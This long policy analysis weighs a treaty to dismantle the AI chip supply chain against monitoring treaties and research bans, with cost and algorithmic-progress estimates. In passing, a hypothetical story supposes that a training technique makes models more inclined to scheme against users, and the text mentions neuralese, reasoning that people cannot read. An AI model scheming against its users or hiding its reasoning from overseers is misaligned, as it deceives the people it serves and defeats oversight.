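People are harder to control than machines. Few researchers can advance the most capable AI, and a country outside the treaty would gain a great deal for its programme if even some of them moved there. MIRI's draft would therefore require each member state to forbid its citizens and companies to fund, teach, equip or work for banned research anywhere in the world. Those who did so could face arrest. Former AI developers would get paid positions in safer fields, which would also make them more expensive for anyone else to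 hire. Members might also be tempted to move their own banned research to a country that inspectors could not enter.

MIRI proposes winning over reluctant governments with access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with the cost of monitoring, which burdens small countries most. Countries that stayed out would first face import bans on their AI services, then wider trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans.

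Dismantling would change these terms. A coalition that had destroyed its clusters could not offer access to them, so joining would lose its main attraction. It could instead offer money and a secure supply of the ordinary chips that every economy needs. The threats would be stronger, because no new AI chips would be made for smugglers to divert. But a country that kept its data centres while the great powers destroyed theirs would gain far more than it could under a monitoring treaty. The coalition would have to collect the 9 million chips held outside it at about the same time as its own, or its members would have good reason to delay giving up theirs.

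A treaty binds only the countries that agree to it, but the draft from If Anyone Builds It reserves AI chips and the means of making them for its members. Its notes compare a single superintelligence built by an outsider to a mass exchange of nuclear weapons. They also point out that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with 191 parties, did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting the bomb. A few such exceptions would defeat a treaty against superintelligence. Abecassis, who works at MIRI, therefore presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

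### From sanctions to strikes

Under *Article XII* of the draft treaty, a member of such a coalition may take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, is building superintelligence or is about to try. Except in emergencies, it must start with milder measures, which are trade restrictions or sanctions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may sabotage the work with cyberattacks, seize chips, or disable data centres and other facilities by military force.

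The article also requires attackers to keep civilian harm as low as practicable and forbids them from using the treaty as a pretext to take territory or overthrow a government. They must publicly state what they are attacking, why, and what would make them stop. They must stop once the work has ended or the other side has given up its hardware. Members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions, and the treaty's governing council reviews each attack.

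Scher and colleagues admit that most treaties leave such threats unspoken. They want the threats in writing because they think deterrence would make the agreement work, and because written rules might prevent abuse. Their precedents come mainly from Iraq and Iran. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme and lifted most of them after the 2015 deal. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States did the same nine days later.

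These cases suggest that force delays a programme more often than it ends one. Iran installed more centrifuges soon after Stuxnet. After the 2025 strikes, inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a larger and more secret programme, which came close to producing a bomb ten years later.

A chip programme would be more vulnerable to pressure than a nuclear one. North Korea could mine its own uranium, but no country can yet make every part of an advanced fab by itself, so an export ban on mirrors, lasers and photoresist would do more damage than general sanctions. An attack could also set a fab back by years, because its owner would struggle to replace the machines. Hidden AI chips are more like Iran's uranium, since a government that expected an attack could move them. But if production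 had stopped everywhere, the owner could not replace any chips that were destroyed, whereas under a monitoring treaty it might be able to.

The weakest part of Article XII is that any member may decide for itself that the evidence for an attack is credible, and the council could review that decision only after the attack. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials linked to chemical weapons, but much of the evidence was later discredited. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. Satellite images of a suspected fab could mislead a government in the same way.

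Inspections should reduce such mistakes. Under the draft's dispute rules, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Governments could take much longer to investigate a suspected fab, but they might not have that time with a working cluster of 100,000 chips. In the version that Scher and colleagues published as a paper, inspectors can enter a suspected site only if the governing council agrees unanimously, and its first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to choose between trusting it and attacking it.

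The legal basis for using force is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers argue that this does not cover an attack on a danger that is still years away, and the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The United States and China can veto any Security Council resolution against themselves.

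### Would anyone attack a nuclear power?

Threats of force are most believable against weak countries, but the countries most likely to cheat are the United States and China, which have the most chips to hide and also have nuclear weapons. The promise not to retaliate would mean little to a government that had already broken the treaty and was under attack.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers can deter each other from racing to superintelligence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would sabotage the rival's project, starting with espionage and covert interference and escalating if necessary to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction is a special case of MAIM. Hendrycks complained in the AI 2040 discussion that the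 scenario did not mention MAIM, and a member of the project apologised and promised to cite it.

Critics doubted that the threat would work. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether governments could see a rival's progress clearly enough to know when to act, and whether sabotage would set the rival back far enough. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by three analysts at the American research organisation RAND, was sceptical of the comparison with nuclear deterrence. One difference is that a nuclear power threatens to respond after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government would have to strike first, on uncertain intelligence. American officials discussed a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, but the United States never started one.

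Dismantling would answer some of this criticism, since any large working cluster would be a violation, however capable its AI. But it would not make bombing a nuclear power any safer. If the United States or China were caught running a hidden project, other countries would probably respond with publicity and sanctions, then threaten to rebuild their own chip production. If the treaty had dismantled the supply chain, carrying out that threat would be slow. A country that discovered its rival had 100,000 hidden chips might need ten years or more to produce a similar number.

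Force has already been used against less protected sites. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and flooding from the fire-fighting systems, and advised its customers in the region to move their work elsewhere. The attacks were not meant to stop an AI project, and the sites were commercial buildings within easy range, so they are weak evidence of how an attack on a guarded facility deep inside a large country would go. They did show that a data centre is hard to protect and that a few cheap weapons can put one out of service. Unlike Amazon's customers, the owner of the world's last large cluster would have no other data centre to move its work to.

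## Comparison with restricting algorithmic progress

Destroying AI chips would not stop researchers from finding ways to do more with those that remained. AI has improved because developers used more compute and found better algorithms, so a treaty could try to limit either. MIRI's draft and Plan A would restrict research as well as hardware, but in quite different ways.

### Banning, publishing or hiding new methods

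The draft by Scher and colleagues would impose a worldwide ban on research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training over sites that inspectors don't monitor, and better AI chips. Members also could not publish prohibited work. Some less dangerous research would remain legal if governments monitored and reported it, and research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would be unrestricted. An international office would set these boundaries and adjust them as the field changed.

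Governments have restricted knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. Nobody knows whether this rule would survive in the Supreme Court, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that wanted to explain the hydrogen bomb. American officials have also placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents for encryption, and export rules treated encryption as a weapon until 1996. Encryption is the closer parallel to AI research because both consist of mathematics and software. It had spread around the world before the export rules changed.

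Plan A would let research continue but require companies to publish almost all of it, so that governments could see each new technique and ban the dangerous ones. In *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, new models would come only from special research data centres, and anyone could ask for the code, experiments and results inside. To keep the trained models secret, the data centres would send out only about one megabyte per second, and a copy of everything sent would be public. At that rate, a description of a new algorithm would take about a second to send, while a one-terabyte model would take 12 days.

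Publication is also meant to slow research by making it less profitable. A company that must share a discovery with its competitors at once has less reason to pay for it. The supplement gives the example of neuralese, internal AI reasoning that people can't read. Many researchers would rather avoid it, but each company fears that another will develop it first. If every company could see what the others were doing, none would need to start developing it. Publication probably wouldn't slow research enough by itself. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors has accepted that most of the slowdown has to come from regulators.

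Open research would make the regulators' job easier. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to send AI companies narrow questions, each with an obvious link to the risk it was studying, and then wait for answers that lawyers had checked. A friend of the researcher compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. With full publication, outsiders could check whether a company was following a rule, and regulators would not have to anticipate every loophole when writing it. The researcher still calls full publication "a very tall order", because it would wipe out some of the companies' most valuable secrets and much of the American lead over China.

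Another commenter on the announcement wanted the opposite policy, under which only researchers with security clearances would learn about advanced methods, sharing those methods would be a serious crime, and American and Chinese officials would work permanently in each other's laboratories. The commenter argued that AI has advanced mainly because researchers gave their discoveries away. Google, for example, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

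Algorithms are hard to keep secret because researchers can remember them when they leave. By the supplement's very rough estimates, 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under full publication, and 47 percent would leak if auditors released only edited reports but researchers could come and go. The estimate falls to 14 percent only if researchers live inside the data centre and send nothing out. Even then, a participant in the discussion pointed out, both governments would know any efficient recipe for superintelligence that their researchers found, and either could use it in secret. The commenter agreed that this would be very bad and valued secrecy mainly for the delay.

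Under a dismantling treaty, keeping algorithmic research secret seems better than publishing it. Publication mainly helps by letting outsiders check whether new models are safe, and there would be few new models to check. Published papers would also help a covert project with 100,000 hidden GPUs.

### Enforcement compared with hardware

Limits on research and limits on hardware differ at every stage of enforcement:

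| | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Chips, lithography machines and fabs | Researchers and training runs, since ideas have no unit |
| Who can hide it | Mostly governments and large companies | Anyone with a good memory |
| How a breach shows | Missing serial numbers, power use, construction, orders for parts | Unfamiliar code, a surprisingly capable model, a whistleblower |
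| Whether governments can undo a breach | Yes, by destroying the hardware | Rarely, once several people know the method |

The lack of a unit rules out some of the simplest kinds of regulation. A treaty can limit a country to 10,000 chips, but there is no comparable way to set a quota for algorithmic ideas. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, a government limits the total amount of something and lets companies trade shares of it. *Plan A* favours such schemes, but *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* concedes that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up this way.

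Inspectors would have to watch people instead, and it is unclear how many. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Watching a few hundred people is feasible, but it would be enough only if the next important idea came from one of them. By comparison, the world has about 370 EUV machines, and a newcomer working alone could not build one.

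Restricting algorithmic progress would take more than knowing where researchers work. Barnett and colleagues think that deciding which research to ban and monitoring what researchers do on their computers would take significant further work. A hardware treaty also requires monitoring former chip engineers, but they would need a factory and years of work to do any harm.

Inspectors might detect a breach of a research ban when someone used the result. Under MIRI's draft, they would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research. This would catch a careless company but not a covert project whose chips the inspectors haven't found. Hardware controls therefore make research bans easier to enforce. If hardly anyone has a large cluster, a forbidden idea is less dangerous until someone who knows it gets the chips to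 use it.

The strongest argument for concentrating on hardware is that breaches are easier to undo. A smuggled chip helps one owner and inspectors can shred it, whereas a leaked algorithm can permanently help everyone who has a computer. Compulsory publication would be irreversible for the same reason. One practical advantage of legal research bans is that governments can lift them in a day. If governments had scrapped the lithography industry and later decided that AI was safe, they might need 10 to 20 years to rebuild it.

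### The case of the slow regulator

The July commenter who proposed dismantling the supply chain also imagined how Plan A's controls on research might work in practice. In the story, India's leading AI company publishes a paper about training data that makes its model smoother to use. India's lenient regulator approves it. Some academics feel the model has also become smarter, though the standard tests don't show it, and they complain to the American AI safety institute that the paper leaves out important details.

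The institute has only 200 staff, because an agency can't easily more than double in size each year. Fifty of them joined because they worry that a data centre in the ocean is harming fish. The institute is also handling complaints about a biased European model, a Brazilian model that is too persuasive, and American companies that China and India accuse of hiding research. By the time the institute has talked to the Indian regulator, Europeans and two American companies have probably copied the technique. A month later, researchers find signs that the technique may make models more inclined to scheme against their users. After another month, the institute asks the president to make other countries stop using it, which may require threatening war because of a technical test result.

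The commenter concluded that bureaucracy would slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and that companies and countries willing to bend the rules would get ahead. The commenter trusted governments to control "physical objects" such as chips, fabs and EUV machines much more competently.

The twofold limit is a guess, and the story leaves out some of Plan A's advantages. Plan A's regulators would have capable AI assistants, although the commenter doubted that these would fix the dysfunction. Governments have also struggled to control physical objects, and an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. But the story identifies a real weakness, which is that each decision depends on experts agreeing that a technique is dangerous, and the technique spreads while they argue. An inspector who finds an EUV machine in a country that has promised to have none doesn't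 need a committee to decide whether the promise was broken. One of Plan A's authors has said that a version relying mainly on limits to compute would be easier to enforce.

### How long better algorithms would take to replace lost chips

If research continued, developers could eventually do with a few chips what once took many. Suppose that a fraction f of the world's compute survives, and that the compute needed for a given level of AI halves every T months. After n halvings, developers need only 1/2^n as much as before. They have made up for the loss when 1/2^n equals f, so:

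time to regain the lost ground = T × log2(1/f)

If one chip in a thousand survived and the compute needed for a given capability halved every 8 months, algorithmic progress would offset the loss of chips in about 80 months (8 × log2(1,000)). If progress were four times slower, it would take about 27 years.

The 8-month figure comes from a 2024 analysis of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relied on a 2024 study for its figure on algorithmic efficiency, but newer estimates fall both above and below it.

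*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress among the most advanced models at about ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40. It compares models built with the same training recipe to estimate how much extra ability comes from extra compute, then attributes the remaining improvement to better algorithms. Most of the uncertainty comes from the first step. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the gains from individual inventions and could account for only about 2.1-fold a year up to 2023. They counted only the efficiency of initial training, so they missed later advances such as reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in initial training.

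The table applies the formula to each rate and gives the time to regain the lost ground in years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Halving time | 99% of compute destroyed | 99.9% destroyed | 99.9% destroyed, progress four times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 11 months | 6.2 | 9.3 | 37 |
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 8 months | 4.4 | 6.6 | 27 |
| 9-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 3.8 months | 2.1 | 3.1 | 13 |
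| 40-fold (its upper estimate) | 2.3 months | 1.2 | 1.9 | 7.5 |

Unless it is slowed, algorithmic progress would cancel even a 99.9 percent cut in hardware within ten years at every rate in the table. Leaving 0.1 percent of the hardware instead of 1 percent would add only about one to three years. Slowing research fourfold would add much more. If regulators managed the twofold slowdown that the commenter considered the maximum, progress in the 8-month case would take 13 years instead of 6.6 to cancel the 99.9 percent cut, which would be well worth the effort.

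The formula measures only how long developers take to return to their pre-treaty level. Without a treaty, they would have advanced beyond it, since the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If algorithms improve threefold in the same year, the combined gain is fifteenfold. Halting the growth of compute would reduce that to threefold, so progress would be much slower but would continue.

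The total surviving compute can also be misleading, because a treaty would break it into small clusters. Sixteen H100s would need about 1,980 years to repeat the Grok 4 training run, so algorithms would have to become about 2,000 times more efficient for one of these clusters to do it in a year. That would take ten years if efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year, or three and a half if it grew ninefold. Memory limits would probably lengthen these times. A model like Grok 4 is not superintelligence, but a legal cluster that could train one would be a serious problem for a treaty meant to last for decades.

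### Does algorithmic progress itself need compute?

These times would be much longer if researchers also needed large amounts of compute to find better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten, far below the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 analysis.

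Most of the gap came from inventions that help more as models get bigger. The most important was the transformer, which replaced an older kind of neural network called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gave even an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Together these two changes explain 88 percent of the gains that the study could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

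Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Developers with few chips would gain less from a new method. They might also not notice that it was good, because a method that looked mediocre in a small test, or made a small model worse, could still be excellent at a large scale.

The evidence has two weaknesses as support for dismantling. First, the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. Second, the study's small-scale results apply to very small training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms over a decade might have been only twentyfold, but 16 H100s can perform that many operations in little more than a second. They could complete a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for which the study estimates a 3,360-fold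 total gain, in about 19 days. The clusters that a treaty might leave in private hands could therefore benefit from most of the known improvements.

They could probably also discover some new ones. The study's experiments with tiny models showed the transformer's growing advantage, although the researchers knew what to look for. A 16-chip limit would mainly hold back inventions whose benefits appear only in much larger runs. Negotiators would have to set a lower limit or license fewer clusters to slow research further.

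A member of the AI Futures Project used the group's forecasting model to test how compute affects research. With Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, AI can fully automate coding in 2030, and superintelligence follows 16 months later. If the compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, AI can't fully automate coding until 2039, and superintelligence takes well over five more years.

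In the model, two effects of similar size produce this result. Training runs stop getting bigger, and researchers improve algorithms more slowly because they have less compute for experiments than they would have had. One assumption, based partly on interviews and surveys, is that ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times more productive. Without a halt, growing compute would provide about 70 percent of the growth in research effort, and additional people most of the rest. After a halt, the pace of algorithmic progress gradually falls towards 30 percent of what it would have been, and averages about half of what it would have been over the 12 years. Freezing compute alone would therefore slow algorithmic progress about as much as the July commenter thought regulators could at best.

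A later halt gains much less. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, the model predicts automated coding in March 2031, only about a year later than without a halt. By 2029 developers have two more years' worth of chips, which they keep using, and have already made most of the necessary progress. The loss of future growth takes years to have its full effect, and automated coding arrives before then. The halt still lengthens the later step to superintelligence from 16 months to four years. Since the start of 2027 is only weeks away, no treaty could realistically achieve the nine-year delay just by freezing compute.

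Destroying chips reduces the existing stock, so it would slow research immediately. If research slows 2.5-fold for every tenfold cut in compute, as the model assumes, destroying 99 percent of compute would make research 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times slower. If the compute needed for a given capability would otherwise halve every 8 months, making up for the lost compute would take about 28 years instead of 4.4. After a 99.9 percent cut, research would be almost 16 times slower and the recovery would take a century. These numbers are unreliable, because the assumption describes modest changes to a growing industry. Researchers who lost their chips might find ways to work without them, or they might leave the field. But the calculation shows why the pace of research matters more to the result than the exact percentage of chips destroyed.

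### A new method that runs on modest hardware

All of these estimates assume that AI continues to improve in roughly the way it has so far. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, expects superintelligence to come from a different method. In a passage that a commenter quoted to the AI Futures Project, he argues that progress depends on "researchers playing with toy models" and publishing what they find. Once they find the right method, tens of thousands of groups around the world might be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. If that is correct, inspectors could find every large data centre and still not prevent someone from training one.

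Scher and colleagues take the possibility seriously. People learn from far less data than current AI models, so more efficient ways of learning evidently exist. Sudden improvements have also happened before. According to the 2024 estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, as much as two years of ordinary progress. A small group working on another kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that such a project would be hard to detect, which is one reason their draft covers research outside machine learning.

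A reply in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that there have rarely been sudden leaps that work with much less compute than the leading companies use. Plan A would not obviously make them more likely, since people can already look for them. The transformer is a weak example of what Byrnes fears, because its advantage is greatest in large models. A brain-like method would probably run well on GPUs too, and if so, having many GPUs would make it easier to develop. Someone who already knew how to build superintelligence might be able to run it in one modest data centre, but discovering the method using only that data centre would be much harder.

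Some people who want to stop AI worry that removing compute would push researchers towards this kind of method. AI companies now put most of their money and talent into large language models. If those models can never become superintelligent, the companies are wasting resources that might otherwise go into something more dangerous. A ban on new data centres would free those resources while the companies were still rich and had thousands of researchers to reassign. Even if language models can become superintelligent, a company that can't buy more chips has a stronger reason to look for better algorithms.

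A ban could also slow research on other methods. The success of language models attracted the large investments in AI, and the models help researchers with their work, including work on other methods. A ban would signal that governments don't want superintelligence in any form, which should discourage investors and students. The worry about redirected research is most convincing for a moratorium on new data centres, because the companies would keep their existing chips and income. Dismantling would destroy the chips and most of the income. A few determined researchers would carry on, but they would have trouble finding the money to employ thousands of others.

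If a method that needed only a few chips appeared, destroying more fabs would not help. Governments would have to control consumer hardware, and Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for that among the least developed on their list. The only protection would be to stop people from finding or spreading the method, which is the kind of enforcement governments are worst at. Dismantling is therefore a poor response to the danger Byrnes describes, although it is a good one to AI that depends on scale.

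### Limiting hardware first

Forethought's alternative to Plan A, a reversible ban on new data centres and fabs, would also let software improve slowly. During the ban, governments would learn whether inspectors could eliminate covert projects and whether threats to destroy data centres were believable.

The main drawback of this approach is that covert projects could steal the new algorithms. Forethought suggests improving security and steering researchers towards methods that help only very large projects. Companies could also design their software and chips together, so the software runs badly on anyone else's hardware. Both ideas fit the finding that the most valuable inventions have tended to favour large models.

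After a dismantling treaty, neither idea would work. Lawful projects would have at most a few chips, so any method their researchers found useful would, almost by definition, work with a few chips. A covert project with a larger cluster could take the same method further. A treaty that destroyed the hardware but left research unrestricted would therefore encourage the methods most likely to defeat it. Limits on research are thus more important after dismantling than under the construction ban that Forethought prefers.

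Barnett and colleagues think a halt to chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades even without restrictions on existing chips or research, though they think both restrictions would help. The estimates above support a delay that long only if losing compute makes research several times slower. Three of the same researchers at MIRI helped write the later draft treaty, in which they call limits on research necessary. That draft leaves existing chips in place, so better algorithms could immediately make them more dangerous.

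A dismantling treaty could probably use a narrower ban than MIRI's. It would mainly need to cover methods for training general-purpose AI on small or scattered clusters. It would not need to regulate every improvement to a chatbot, because few people could train one. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with funding and publication, since most researchers want a legal job and the respect of their peers. Such rules would not stop a state from running a secret laboratory, but they would reduce the number of people whose published work could help it.

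## Economic cost and the chance of agreement

Even a government that accepted the case for destroying AI hardware could balk at the cost. A treaty that destroyed nearly all AI chips and closed the EUV fabs would wipe out roughly $10 trillion of wealth, most of it in the share prices of about a dozen companies.

### What the hardware and the companies are worth

The cost includes a one-time loss of wealth and a yearly loss of output. Adding them would count some of the money twice, because a share price already reflects the profits investors expect from future sales. TSMC's share price also includes the value of its fabs and EUV machines.

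Current spending gives a rough price for the chips. The five largest cloud companies plan to invest almost $700 billion in 2026. If three-quarters of that goes on AI, and they buy 70 percent of the 30 million H100-equivalents the industry is adding this year, they are paying about $25,000 for each one installed ($525 billion ÷ 21 million). Perhaps $15,000 of that is for chips and servers and $10,000 for buildings and power equipment. At those prices, a stock of 50 million is worth $750 billion, and the data centres around it another $500 billion. Age reduces these values less than usual. CNAS reports that an H100 rents for more now than several years ago, because demand has outrun supply.

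| Asset | Value ($ trillion) | Assumed loss | Cost ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 0.75 | 100% | 0.75 |
| Data-centre buildings and power equipment | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Nvidia | 4.5 | 90% | 4.05 |
| Broadcom and AMD | 2.0 | 60% | 1.2 |
| TSMC | 1.3 | 70% | 0.9 |
| ASML | 0.7 | 60% | 0.4 |
| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| The five cloud companies | 12 | 20%, minus 0.7 for hardware counted above | 1.7 |
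| OpenAI and Anthropic, without the stakes held by companies above | 0.6 | 90% | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **10.3** |

The percentages are rough judgements. The company values date from around the start of 2026, except for ASML's, which passed $700 billion in June (Casteels, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, 2026). ASML was worth a little over $400 billion in January, so the other values may also be out of date, and the total could easily be off by several trillion dollars. For comparison, technology shares lost about $5 trillion when the dot-com bubble burst between 2000 and 2002, when the economy was much smaller.

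A ban on everything that needs DUV would cost far more. It would destroy most of the chip companies' remaining $2.5 trillion in value and hurt their customers too. Apple, for example, was worth about $4 trillion and would soon have almost no new products to sell.

### Output lost each year

If an H100-equivalent rents for $1.50 an hour and is in use 60 percent of the time, 50 million of them bring in about $390 billion a year (50 million × 8,760 hours × 0.6 × $1.50). Some of that pays for research on future models, but many users get more value from AI than they pay for. Any such estimate soon goes out of date. CNAS reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026.

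Phones, PCs and ordinary servers bring in roughly $900 billion a year. An EUV ban would send their makers back to DUV fabs with little spare capacity, and sales might fall by 40 percent in the first few years. That would be about three times the decline from the 2026 memory shortage, which analysts cited by CNAS expect to shrink the PC market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent.

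The 2021 chip shortage shows what a broader ban could do. Carmakers left vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. CNAS puts the industry's loss at $210 billion. The shortage cut production by about 7.7 million vehicles that year, so the industry lost about $27,000 per missing vehicle. At that rate, losing a normal year's entire production of about 90 million vehicles would cost the industry about $2.4 trillion.

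| Sales lost per year ($ trillion) | EUV ban | Ban on all DUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI services and research | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Phones, PCs and ordinary servers | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Cars | Little | 2.4 |
| Medical, industrial and network equipment | Little | Not estimated, but large |
| **Total** | **0.8** | **More than 3.7** |

Lost sales overstate the long-run damage, because workers and materials would move to other uses. The $700 billion that the cloud companies had planned to invest could also be invested elsewhere. But builders and equipment suppliers would lose their contracts immediately, and a recession would be likely.

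Critics of the proposal often object that hospitals, banks, the power grid and the rest of modern life depend on computing. Supporters reply that they want to remove only the advanced chips used for AI. That reply is fair for an EUV ban, which would make electronics scarcer and more expensive but leave existing computers running. It is wrong for a DUV ban, which would cut off the supply of older chips that Joris Teer of the EUISS, an EU research agency, calls "the nervous system of the global economy".

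The strength of the reply also depends on the plan it defends. A reader of Krueger's post *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* pointed out that Krueger seems to expect smartphones and laptops to stay in production, yet also talks of closing mines that supply silicon for all kinds of chips. *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, by a former adviser to the US government on chip export controls, points out that AI chips themselves have many legitimate uses. Even the narrowest ban would end most of these uses.

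The largest cost may be lost growth. World output is about $120 trillion a year. If AI would otherwise have added one percentage point to annual growth, the world would forgo about $1.2 trillion in the first year and $12 trillion in the tenth, for a total of about $65 trillion over the decade. Nobody knows whether one point is the right number. Any pause that stopped AI from improving would sacrifice some of this growth, but dismantling would sacrifice more, because it would also take away the models people already use.

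### Would the crash be only twice as large as Plan A's?

The July commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected a huge stock-market crash, but doubted that the total financial loss would be more than double the loss under Plan A. Share prices already assume rapid growth in AI, and Plan A would also interrupt that growth.

Someone replied that investors would much prefer delayed growth to cancelled growth. Delaying an enormous boom by 100 years seems more than twice as bad as delaying it by 10, unless most of its value disappears in the first decade. Real interest rates are too low for that, since markets usually value something due in ten years at more than half of what it would be worth today. The share of today's value lost through a delay is:

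share lost = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

| Yearly discount rate, after inflation | Lost in a 10-year delay | Lost in a 100-year delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 86% | 4.8 |
| 5% | 39% | 99% | 2.6 |
| 7% | 49% | 99.9% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 61% | Nearly 100% | 1.6 |

The reply is right for safe government bonds, which pay about 2 percent after inflation. But shares in AI companies are much riskier, and American shares have returned close to 7 percent a year over the long run. At that rate, the commenter's factor of two is almost exactly right.

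But Plan A is milder than a ten-year delay. AI keeps improving during the decade, and companies sell far more chips than they do now. The commenter accepted this but predicted investors would still panic, because Plan A begins with a temporary shutdown and then puts American data centres within China's reach. The commenter revised their guess to a crash 30 to 50 percent as large as the one under dismantling. The other person thought a 30 percent chance of losing all compute would justify a crash at least 30 percent as large, but that investors should put the chance at about half that.

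If dismantling cost $10 trillion, Plan A would cost $3 trillion to $5 trillion on the commenter's estimate, or perhaps $1.5 trillion on the other. The commenter's main point was that the crash and the outcry from industry would be among the biggest obstacles to either plan. That seems correct, though a government could more easily promise investors a recovery if the fabs were still standing.

### Who would pay whom

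The cost of the buyouts Krueger proposes depends mostly on whether owners are paid for their hardware or for their lost profits. Paying for shredded chips and abandoned data centres would cost about $1 trillion. Thirty advanced fabs at $20 billion each, including their machines, would add $600 billion. Compensating shareholders for everything in the asset table would cost $10 trillion.

Under American law, the lower figure is more likely. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, normally at market price and without covering lost business profits. In 1887 the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed a brewer nothing when the state banned beer, even though the ban made his brewery almost worthless. Under these rules, a cloud company could expect payment for the chips that inspectors shredded, but Nvidia's shareholders might get little for the chips the company could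 no longer sell. Many of those shareholders are pension funds, so politicians would come under pressure to pay more than the law required.

Governments have bought out whole categories of property before. Australia bought about 650,000 guns after a massacre in 1996 and paid for them with a temporary income-tax levy. Germany agreed to pay two energy companies €4.35 billion to close their lignite power plants early. Both schemes cost far less than $1.6 trillion. Spread over ten years, that sum would come to $160 billion a year, less than a quarter of what the five cloud companies plan to invest in 2026.

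The bonus for undeclared chips would add little to the total. 660,000 H100-equivalents are thought to have been smuggled into China. Paying $30,000 for each of them, twice the estimated price, would cost about $20 billion.

Dividing the bill between countries would be harder. If members paid into a common fund according to the size of their economies, Chinese and European taxpayers would compensate American technology companies, which own most of the chips. More plausibly, each country would pay its own chip owners, and a common fund would compensate Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Members would also have to agree on a valuation date, because share prices would fall as soon as investors took the negotiations seriously.

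### The United States and China

The United States would give up the most. ASML's chief executive said that the country buys 80 percent of advanced chips, according to Zafar's *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race* (2026). Krueger considers the United States the main obstacle to an agreement, because it is so far ahead and is racing so hard.

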